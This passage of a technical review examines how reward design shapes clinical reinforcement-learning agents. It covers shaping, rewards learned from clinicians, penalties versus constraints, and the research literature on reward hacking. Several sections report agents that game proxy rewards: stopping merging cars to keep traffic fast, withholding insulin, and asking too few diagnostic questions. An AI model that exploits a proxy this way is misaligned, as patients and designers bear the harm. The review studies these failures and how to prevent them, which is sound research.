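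The same reward appears to have a sign error. As printed, when the PF ratio is below 300, the agent loses a point if the ratio rises by more than 20% and gains a point if it falls by more than 20%. A higher ratio is better, so an agent trained on the printed version would earn points when a patient with poor oxygenation gets worse. This may be only a mistake in the write-up, but readers can't tell which version the experiments used.

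### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

It is possible to add feedback at every step without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how good state $s$ looks, and adds this to the reward whenever the patient moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same. The proof needs only addition. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards sum to

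$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That depends on the patient's condition before the agent has done anything, so it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the ranking of policies can't change.

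Suppose the potential is minus the NEWS2 score and $\gamma$ is 0.98. The ward patient's score rises from 2 to 6 and then falls back to 2. The agent gets −3.88 for the rise and +4.04 for the recovery. The discounted total is 0.08, the same as if the score had stayed at 2 for both steps. The agent gets immediate feedback that something has gone wrong, but it gains nothing overall if the patient gets worse and then better. With a plain bonus for every improvement, the agent could collect the bonus again after each relapse.

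Shaping can't fix a reward that was already wrong. If the original weights put the alarm threshold at 1.7%, shaping won't change it. The proof also applies only to the optimal policy, and a network trained on limited records may learn a different one, with or without shaping.

### Clinical rewards built from potentials

Xu and colleagues used potentials in a system called medR, but they gave up the guarantee on purpose. They argue that preserving the best policy makes sense only if the original reward already describes ideal care, and they don't think that survival alone does. So medR has no survival reward underneath. Its whole reward is:

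$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1) - \Phi(s_t,t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

The potential is higher when readings are closer to healthy values, and it gives less weight to old readings. In the sepsis example, a mean blood pressure of 75 mmHg scores best, and a reading loses 63% of its weight after six hours. Xu and colleagues also made the potential halve every 48 hours to discourage longer stays. The term $C$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the dose so that the agent prefers the lower dose when two treatments have the same effect.

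A language model picks up to seven important readings from summary statistics, and clinicians check its choices. The model then writes 20 candidate reward functions as code. Xu and colleagues score each candidate on past records by whether patients with higher total reward survived and stayed stable, whether the reward avoided relying on old measurements, and whether it favoured improvement at low doses. They keep the candidate that best balances the three.

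In the sum from the previous section, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the patient's condition at the end of the record minus the penalty for treatment. A dangerous fall in blood pressure on the first night therefore doesn't reduce the agent's total reward if the patient has recovered by the last reading. Xu and colleagues write that the decay over time forces the agent to stabilise patients early, but under their formula an early recovery earns more only if it also ends the episode sooner. An agent meant to catch short periods of danger would need a separate penalty for the time spent in them.

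Xu and colleagues tested medR on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on kidney replacement therapy. They estimated how each policy would have scored under a common reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better. The medR row is for the version that used GPT-4.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Kidney replacement |
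|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| End of stay only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Step by step only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

medR's clearest gain over the hand-written rewards is in ventilation. In sepsis it is barely ahead of the step-by-step reward, and their confidence intervals overlap. In kidney replacement it is level with the end-of-stay reward, and both intervals are more than 30 points wide.

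The comparison scores agents with DeepSeek-R1's reward, which probably gives credit for better readings at each step. If so, it will favour agents trained on similar rewards over agents trained on survival. The gap between −45.3 and −12.4 in sepsis is therefore poor evidence that medR would save more patients, as is its large lead over the clinicians.

### Learning the reward from what clinicians did

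Instead of writing the weights, a designer can try to infer them from clinicians' decisions. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied it to taking patients off ventilators and setting their sedative doses. They wrote a reward with seven terms, covering things such as stable vital signs and time on the ventilator, and left the weights open. They then assumed that a clinician in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

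$$\Pr(a \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$$

where $Q^*$ is the best achievable return under a given set of weights and $\alpha$ says how reliably clinicians pick the best action. The method tries many sets of weights and looks for those that make the recorded decisions most probable.

The inferred weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. An agent trained with them matched 53.9% of the clinicians' decisions in 141 test admissions, compared with 53.5% for an agent trained with seven equal weights and between 14% and 24% for three agents with random weights. The choice of weights can therefore affect behaviour greatly, although the inferred and equal weights gave almost the same result. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors put more weight on stable vital signs and time on the ventilator than on the other terms, but the records provide little evidence that doctors weight the seven terms unequally.

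More data would not fully solve this problem. Potential-based shaping shows that very different rewards can have the same best policy, so we could not tell which reward a clinician had in mind even from complete, accurate records of optimal decisions.

Yu and colleagues describe the term with the largest inferred weight as the penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but their printed formula adds it to the reward instead of subtracting it. Taken literally, the formula would mean that doctors value keeping patients on the ventilator, which raises a further question about the paper's conclusion.

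Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that clinicians were close to optimal. Tan and colleagues object that clinicians' expertise and hospitals' protocols vary too much for that. Yu and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. On sedative doses, their agent matched clinicians 63% of the time in patients who needed a breathing tube more than once, but only 45% of the time in patients who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt. They also excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, so the method had few examples, if any, of the outcome it is most important to penalise.

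### Learning the reward from comparisons

A weaker assumption is that someone can say which of two hospital stays went better. Tan and colleagues took these judgments from discharge summaries. A language model read the summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays and gave each stay a score from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. A second network learned a reward for each step such that stays with higher scores got higher totals. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the totals for two stays, the model's probability that stay $i$ went better is:

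$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

A lead of 2 points, for example, gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the scores. It puts more weight on pairs whose scores are far apart and on summaries that contain more information about sepsis treatment.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. They agreed with the language model about as well as with each other (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is complete agreement). Tan and colleagues then trained a sepsis agent on the learned reward and compared its doses with the doses patients had received. Patients whose doses were further from the agent's choices had fewer days free of organ support. This link was stronger than for agents trained on survival or on early-warning scores, while the link with mortality was about as strong as for the survival-trained agent. The pattern also appeared,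 more weakly, in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

These are associations in old records, and some arise partly from the information given to the language model. It could read where each patient went after discharge and whether they had started dialysis, so the learned reward is bound to track outcomes that depend on those facts. The learned reward also penalised high doses in patients with mild organ failure. This could be because high doses harm such patients, or only because doctors gave high doses to patients who were sicker than their scores suggested.

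A reward learned this way also reflects the habits of the people who write the summaries. A death after a long and largely irreversible illness scores 2, while a sudden and possibly avoidable one scores 1. If doctors tend to describe avoidable deaths as inevitable, the agent will get a better reward for the decisions that led to them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the notes or in the language model can carry over.

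Another weakness is that the score describes the whole stay. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) addresses this problem in methods that learn from ranked treatment records. Most decisions are made while the patient is stable and any reasonable choice would do, but a ranking of whole stays gives them as much credit as the few that determine whether the patient goes into shock. The paper proposes estimating which decisions mattered and shifting credit towards them.

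### Reward design as the bottleneck

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025), in *Reward the Reward Designer*, argue that reward design is the main obstacle to reinforcement learning on clinical data. A game comes with a score, but in medicine someone has to construct, validate and interpret the reward. They want researchers to benchmark and publish rewards, and to get credit for this as a research contribution in its own right.

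Changing only the reward weights cut the share of clinicians' decisions that Yu and colleagues' agents matched from a half to a seventh. Two published ventilator rewards have signs that contradict their purpose. Running one improving patient and one worsening patient through each formula would have revealed the errors.

But a better reward would not remove every obstacle. In Haque and colleagues' simulator, the network with overrides scored higher on the same reward than the network alone, so a better policy existed than the one training found. A heavier penalty for misses might have helped, though the network would still have had to learn from rare events. With real patients, another obstacle is that old records show only what happened under the doses clinicians chose, and no reward can supply the outcomes of other doses.

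## How reward trade-offs change what agents do

A designer can calculate which policy a reward favours, but training may produce a different one. The most direct way to check is to train several agents that differ only in their reward and compare their behaviour. This is easiest in a simulator, where every agent can treat the same patients and researchers can observe what alternative decisions would have led to.

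### An agent that pays for its questions

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built three simulated tasks in which an agent asks about a patient and then commits to a decision. The agent is MedGemma 4B, a small medical language model. In the diagnostics task, the patient has chest or abdominal pain and a hidden risk level (none, moderate or high). The agent can ask about 18 findings, such as low blood pressure or severe breathlessness, and the simulator answers yes or no. The agent then picks one of five actions, including emergency treatment. The reward for the whole case is

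$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n$$

where $U(\mu,a)$ is the value of action $a$ for a patient at risk level $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81, so another question pays only if its answer improves the decision by more than 0.03 on average. Murphy and Saenz set the values of $U$ by hand, and clinical experts have not validated them.

Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. That policy asks roughly 3.9 questions per patient and scores 0.161 higher than the best policy that asks none.

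They first trained the agent on this reward alone, using group relative policy optimization, a policy-gradient method. The agent attempts each training case eight times, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Every choice in an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. Two other versions changed how the agent earned reward for asking questions. All the scores below use the original reward.

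| Diagnostics agent | Average reward | Average reward, high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome plus credit for information | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate questioning phase, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate questioning phase, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

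A case counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts comes within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. The second and third rows are averages over three training runs, and the others come from one run each.

Outcome-only training raised the average reward by 0.034, but more than half of that gain came from asking fewer questions rather than from better decisions. The agent asked 0.7 fewer questions per case, which accounted for 0.02 of the gain. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best policy asks for four findings, orders emergency treatment and earns a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17.

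Failures like this barely affect the average. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the fall from 0.160 to 0.098 lowered the overall average by about 0.002. The missed emergencies in Haque and colleagues' simulator had little effect on the average for the same reason.

Two cases are also far too few to measure high-risk performance. The untrained agent could solve one of them, but one of the three outcome-only runs no longer solved it, lowering the average share solved from 0.50 to 0.33. (The article's text gives 0.038, but its results table and the individual runs both give 0.33.) Murphy and Saenz treat the drop as an illustration and put more weight on the 35 moderate-risk cases.

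The policy with the highest reward asks 3.9 questions, so the reward did not favour the shortcut, but training didn't find that policy. Each question immediately lowers the reward by 0.03, and asking raises the reward later only if the agent already knows how to use the answer. An agent that doesn't can raise its reward most easily by asking fewer questions.

### Credit for reducing uncertainty

The version with credit for information earns extra reward during training when its questions reduce uncertainty about the patient's risk level. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H$, which is zero when one level is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The training reward becomes

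$$R_{\text{train}} = U(\mu,a) - 0.03\,n + \lambda\,(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})$$

where $H_{\text{start}}$ is the uncertainty before the first question and $H_{\text{end}}$ is the uncertainty when the agent decides. Suppose there are only two possible levels, and the answer to one question moves the odds from 50:50 to 90:10. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the weight Murphy and Saenz used for diagnostics, the agent gains about 0.07 and pays 0.03 for the question.

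This method is potential-based shaping with negative entropy as the potential, except that the potential doesn't return to zero at the end of the case. The agent therefore keeps the credit for reducing entropy, which can change the best policy, as Murphy and Saenz acknowledge. They call the method credit assignment, although it adds the credit for all the questions into one reward for the whole dialogue. That reward doesn't show which questions helped, but it makes training favour dialogues that end with less uncertainty.

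After training, the agent solved far more moderate-risk cases, and its high-risk reward stayed about the same. It still asked only 2.1 questions per case, and only 1.1 to 1.5 in high-risk cases, where the evidence matters most. The overall average rose so little that the ranges of the training runs overlap.

Murphy and Saenz also tried splitting the task into a phase in which the agent can only ask questions and a phase in which it can only decide, with separate training updates for each. At its best checkpoint, this agent solved both high-risk cases. But they had picked that checkpoint by its score on the test cases, and by the end of training the agent had lost this advantage but still asked the extra questions. It also questioned low-risk patients far too long, and the share of low-risk cases it solved fell from 48% to 4%.

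### Too few questions or too many

The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning for each task. In the dosing task, the agent chooses no treatment, a reduced dose or a full dose of a drug against blood clots, balancing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding. It can ask about six findings, and the best policy asks 2.77 questions on average. Murphy and Saenz trained one agent at each of four weights.

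| Weight $\lambda$ | Average reward | Questions per case | Decisions after one question | Average reward, high clot risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.022 | 2.76 | 74% | 0.396 |
| 0 | −0.012 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | −0.010 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | −0.036 | 2.67 | 62% | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | −0.091 | 4.10 | 31% | 0.446 |

A useful question in this task lowers entropy by about 0.33. At $\lambda = 0.03$, the agent receives a credit of 0.01 for such a question, a third of the penalty for asking it. At 0.1, the credit is 0.033, just enough to offset the penalty. At 0.2, the credit is more than twice the penalty, so asking increases the agent's net reward even when the answer won't change the dose.

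Murphy and Saenz consider $\lambda = 0.1$ the best-calibrated setting because the agent averaged 2.67 questions, close to the best policy's average. But if 62% of decisions came after a single question, the rest must have come after more than five on average, out of six possible findings. The same arithmetic gives about 5.5 questions for the longer dialogues at $\lambda = 0.2$. So raising the weight mainly increased the share of patients whom the agent questioned about nearly everything. Despite the similar average at 0.1, the agent was probably not choosing its questions in the same way as the best policy.

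The last column shows that reporting a high-risk group separately can also mislead. The agent did best for patients with a high clot risk when it asked the fewest questions. Murphy and Saenz attribute this to aggressive treatment based on little information, which suits patients who need the full dose anyway. Similarly, an alarm agent that sounded constantly would miss no events. The high-risk group also included only six of the 60 test cases.

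No setting raised the average reward by much, because the best policy in this task beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075, less than half the margin in diagnostics.

### What further training can undo

Developers often train a language model on examples of good behaviour before using reinforcement learning. Murphy and Saenz tested this order in a task where the agent decides whether to renew a prescription. After training on 800 example dialogues, the agent asked 2.8 questions per case and averaged 0.195 on high-risk cases. Its overall average was 0.318, lower than the untrained model's 0.386, mostly because it asked low-risk patients too many questions.

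Outcome-only reinforcement learning then raised the overall average reward to 0.431 and cut the number of questions to 1.3, but high-risk reward fell to 0.032, well below the untrained model's 0.151. Training with credit for information ended with similar averages of 0.415 overall and 0.043 on high-risk cases. It had still scored 0.205 on high-risk cases at an early checkpoint, so a designer tracking high-risk reward could have stopped training before it collapsed.

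All seven high-risk cases still counted as solved, because a case needs only one good attempt in 12. The share of cases solved therefore did not reflect the risk on a ward, where the agent gets only one attempt.

Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for missing training examples. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the diagnostics training set and tested the resulting agent on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. It averaged 0.337 overall but −0.285 on the high-risk cases. Further training with credit for information raised the high-risk average to 0.092, but the share of those cases it could solve fell from 100% to 14%, because the agent had learned to avoid the worst decisions but not to make the right ones. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the agent never tried emergency treatment, so no reward could reinforce it.

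These results come from one small language model and invented patients whose findings are always clear. Most also come from a single training run. They are good evidence that a rising average can hide a worse policy, but they don't show how often this would happen with real patients.

### Cheap insulin and high scores

In Murphy and Saenz's diagnostics task, the reward favoured a careful policy, but training failed to find it. Reward hacking is the opposite problem, in which the agent gets better at earning a proxy reward and worse at doing what its designers wanted. More training or a larger network tends to make reward hacking worse.

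Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxy rewards in four simulators, covering road traffic, COVID restrictions, a video game and insulin dosing. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them on a reward they had defined as the true one. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, suddenly in four of them. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a highway. Larger networks learned to stop the merging cars altogether, which kept highway traffic fast but left those cars stuck.

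The insulin agent's performance declined without a sudden shift. Every five minutes, the agent received the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and chose the next dose. The proxy reward measured health risk, and the true reward was the patient's total cost, including emergency visits. Larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Many clinicians would still prefer the safer treatment, so the example counts as reward hacking only if cost was the patient's main concern.

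In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the same simulator with the roles reversed. The true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. They compared each agent with a trusted policy, one that behaves acceptably but could be improved. When the trusted policy chose the doses, the two rewards tended to rise and fall together, so the proxy would have looked reasonable in that policy's records. But an agent trained on the proxy saved insulin while the patient's glucose left the healthy range.

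| Insulin agent | True reward, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, with doses kept close to the trusted policy's | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with states and doses kept close | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The agent trained on the proxy alone scored about eight times worse than the trusted policy. Limiting how far its doses could differ from the trusted policy's prevented this failure but brought no improvement over the trusted policy. An agent can give only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step and still cause harm, because it makes 288 such decisions a day and the shortfall adds up.

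### Staying close to a trusted policy

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to penalise the agent for reaching states that the trusted policy rarely visits. They compare how much time each policy spends in each combination of state and action, a distribution called the occupancy measure and written $\mu$. The agent then maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{trusted}})}$$

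where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the proxy return of the agent's policy $\pi$, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the two distributions differ. The measure grows quickly when the agent spends time where the trusted policy seldom goes.

Suppose the only state feature considered is whether glucose is below 54 mg/dL, which is true 1% of the time under the trusted policy. An agent that raises this to 2% incurs a penalty of about $0.1\lambda$. The penalty is $0.9\lambda$ at 10% and $4.9\lambda$ at 50%. If the trusted policy never let glucose fall that low, an agent that did would incur an infinite penalty.

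Real patient states produce too many combinations to list, so a second neural network learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the trusted policy's. Training then lowers the agent's reward wherever this network can easily tell the two apart.

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on $r$, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. In theory, $\lambda$ should be $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so the multiplier is 0.44 when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.87 when $r$ is 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the agent improves on the trusted policy. If that bound is above zero, the agent can't be doing worse than the trusted policy.

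A hospital could not copy this result directly. The −47.6 comes from the best of several values of $\lambda$, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward, and a designer who had that reward wouldn't need the proxy. The penalty also discourages good states that the trusted policy never reaches. On a ward where staff respond late to most deteriorations, it might penalize an agent merely for keeping patients well.

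Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to reduce this dependence by training the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their penalty rises faster as the proxy becomes less reliable. Relative to a standardised proxy reward, it is 0.48 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.73 for a correlation of 0.5. Across five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which is largely expected because the new method optimises the worst case. Their average rewards were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations.

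Another approach is to correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare episodes from the agent with episodes from a trusted policy, ask which went better, and train a neural network on the answers to correct the proxy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse episode over changing the reward for the better one, because a designer's reward function usually fails by over-rewarding behaviour the designer did not foresee.

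In the insulin simulator, this approach beat the trusted policy and every other method tested, including one that kept the agent close to the trusted policy. However, training the agent for longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened its results, so the repair had not removed every way of exploiting the reward. The study also simulated the judgments from the true reward. A real clinician would have to compare pairs of 20-day glucose records, and might often disagree with a colleague about which was better.

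*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) points out that staying near a safe policy can block real improvements as well as reward hacking. The paper's agent checks each surprising experience before learning from it. It trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the experience and one without, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it would score worse by the agent's current estimates. This worked in grid games and simulated robots, but nobody has yet shown that it works for patients. The method also needs initial data free of reward hacking, and the agent's estimates must be good enough to recognise a bad change.

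### Changing the reward in sepsis and ventilation

Researchers using hospital records can change the reward just as easily, but they can only estimate how the resulting agents would have affected patients. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained 69,120 ventilator agents on records from 1,118 intensive care admissions for COVID-19. The agents chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Every agent learned from the ventilator reward with the apparent sign error, but the weight on the reward's step-by-step part took one of six values.

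Roggeveen and colleagues tested each agent with and without a limit on abrupt changes of setting, for a total of 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 scored well under the weight they were trained with, but 44% of those did poorly when scored under the other five weights. An agent can therefore look good simply because it was tested with the same weight it was trained with.

Passing all six tests is limited evidence. Every version of the reward uses the same two parts, so an agent that benefited from a wrong sign in one of them could pass every test. And with so many policies scored on about 335 test admissions, some will do well by luck. One agent in the top tenth had an unexplained bias against combining medium pressure with high oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues found it only by plotting the values the agent gave to each action, and they write that it could rule the agent out for clinical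 use.

The choice of measurements matters as well as their weights. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) defined seven rewards for sepsis using every combination of three pairs of measurements. The pairs were two organ-failure scores, blood pressure with lactate (which often rises when tissues lack oxygen), and blood oxygen with clotting time. They chose the last pair because it was the most important for mortality in a tree-based model.

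Yu and Huang estimate from old records that their learned policy would lower mortality compared with clinicians. But their reward formula, as printed, counts a rise in lactate or clotting time in the same direction as a rise in blood pressure, even though the first two are usually bad signs. The formula makes clinical sense only if the learned weights for lactate and clotting time are negative, so a reader would need to see those weights before trusting the policy.

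Rewarding a sensible measurement can still produce bad treatment. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent that earns a point whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg may learn to favour whatever raises the pressure directly, whether or not the patient is recovering. In the outcome rewards they use for comparison, they count only deaths in intensive care. They argue that an agent penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. Romero-Hernández and Camara counted the 30 days after discharge for their sedation agent, which includes more of what matters to patients but also more that the agent can't control.

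### Choosing the weights for a ward agent

For an alarm agent, the designer could fix the penalty for a false alarm at 10 points and train agents with missed-event penalties of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Only the ratio between the two penalties matters, so it makes sense to multiply the missed-event penalty at each step instead of adding a fixed amount. If the consequences of each decision are immediate, these penalties correspond to alarm thresholds of about 9%, 3%, 1% and 0.3% probability of an event. If the agents behave much the same at all four settings, they have probably not learned the policies that maximise their rewards. Each setting needs several training runs, since agents trained with identical rewards can differ in which rare cases they handle.

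The designer can then plot each trained agent on a chart of missed events against false alarms. Suppose that, for every 100 events, raising the penalty from 300 to 1,000 cuts the missed events from 12 to 8 and adds 400 false alarms. That is 100 more false alarms for each extra event caught, and clinicians can say whether that is worth it. The chart should also show an ordinary risk predictor at several thresholds. If the predictor catches as many events with fewer false alarms, the ward has little reason to use the agent. Once the clinicians have chosen an agent, the designer should test it again on new patients, because the best score among many agents is usually partly due to luck.

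Rare groups need their own points on the chart, showing both kinds of error, and enough cases in each group. If an agent gets both of two high-risk cases right, its true failure rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 1 event in 50, it would have to catch about 150 in a row. A simulator can generate as many high-risk patients as the test needs, but a hospital may have to pool several years of records.

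The designer and a clinician should then read individual episodes, including every one with a missed event, a random sample of the rest, and those with the highest reward, where reward hacking is most likely to appear. Murphy and Saenz looked for decisions the agent made before it had the evidence, emergency treatment without supporting findings, overuse of a safe-looking middle option, and long questioning of low-risk patients. On a ward, the clinician might find an agent that alarms every hour regardless of the readings, or one that delays a decision by repeatedly ordering blood pressure checks.

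Software can help to pick out suspicious agents, but it isn't reliable enough to replace this reading. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector had at least one task on which it rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

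## When to use a constraint instead of a penalty

The simplest way to discourage a dangerous decision is to subtract from the agent's reward when it makes one. Festor, Jia and colleagues did this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022) with the AI Clinician, an agent that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The original agent's reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous decisions from expert opinion and the literature, then counted how often clinicians made them across 984,269 decision points in old records.

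| Hazardous decision | Decision points with a patient at risk | Times clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid at a mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose at a mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid dose at normal blood pressure, with high central venous pressure and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

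Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

They then subtracted 30 points for every hazardous decision in the records and retrained the agent. They found by trial and error that it took a penalty of 30 to change the policy. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. At the same decision points, the original agent recommended 20,079 and the retrained agent 18,929. The retrained agent's total is 12% lower than the clinicians', but only 6% lower than the original agent's.

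So the penalty shifted the agent's behaviour without enforcing a limit. The original AI Clinician gained 100 points when a patient survived and lost 100 when a patient died. If the retrained version kept that scale, 30 points equal a rise of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival, and the agent would probably still choose a hazardous dose whenever it expected a larger rise than that. The original also sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended the same doses to everyone in a group. If one group contained patients with mean pressures of 54 and 60, no penalty could make the agent treat them differently.

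Festor and colleagues argue that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, and they expected some fall because the new reward adds penalties. One penalised decision for every three patients would lower the value by about that much even if survival stayed the same. But these values are weak evidence about survival under either policy, because on a scale from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient with sepsis survives, which is not believable.

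They also list weaknesses in the four definitions. Doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, and central venous pressure is a poor measure of fluid needs. Some clinicians probably made "hazardous" decisions on purpose, for example to keep blood pressure high after bleeding around the brain, or to withhold treatment at the end of life. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, acknowledges the broader objection that sepsis treatment has no ground truth, so critics can call any label of "safe" or "unsafe" subjective. An independent panel of intensive care doctors had reviewed the unsafe scenarios used in that study.

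### A limit kept apart from the reward

A constraint takes the hazard out of the reward and counts it separately. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities that an agent faces. The constrained version adds a safety cost $c_t$ at each step, such as 1 for a missed event and 0 otherwise, and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

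$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr]\le d$$

A policy $\pi$ whose safety cost exceeds the limit $d$ is unacceptable, however high its return. A second limit, such as one on false alarms, has its own safety cost and its own constraint.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also discounts the safety cost. This is mathematically convenient but risky in a hospital, because late misses count for less, just as late penalties do in the reward. An agent could therefore meet the limit by making its mistakes late. Because a hospital stay has an end, the designer can leave the discount out.

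To see how a limit differs from a penalty, suppose that an agent could learn any of three alarm policies. For every 100 real deteriorations, they perform as follows:

| Policy | Missed events | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 150 |
| C | 1 | 600 |

Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a false alarm and $w$ points for a missed event. The total penalties are then $50+8w$ for policy A, $150+4w$ for B and $600+w$ for C. A has the lowest total when $w$ is below 25, B when it is between 25 and 150, and C when it is above 150. Raising $w$ from 30 to 140 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 140 to 160 switches the best policy from B to C and quadruples the false alarms.

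Now suppose that clinicians will accept at most 2 missed events per 100. No weight produces that number, because the agent misses at least 4 when the weight is below 150 and only 1 when it is above. The cheapest way to meet the limit is to use B a third of the time and C two thirds:

$$\tfrac13\times 4+\tfrac23\times 1 = 2 \text{ misses} \qquad\qquad \tfrac13\times 150+\tfrac23\times 600 = 450 \text{ false alarms}$$

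This saves 150 false alarms compared with using C for everyone. At a weight of exactly 150, B, C and every mixture of the two have the same total penalty of 750, so even the right weight does not determine which mixture the agent should use. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that whenever the best policy has to randomise, many policies are equally good under the weighted reward, and some of them break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed set of weights can ensure that an agent spends at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another.

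A weighted penalty can also fail to select a single policy that would meet the limit. Suppose policy D has 2 misses and 500 false alarms, 100 fewer false alarms than C, and treats every patient by the same rule. Its total penalty is $500+2w$. At every value of $w$, either B or C scores better, so training on the weighted reward does not favor D. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes this one of its main arguments against fixed penalties in deep learning. D is the best choice if designers set the limit as a constraint and allow only one rule for all patients.

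### Some patients get the worse policy

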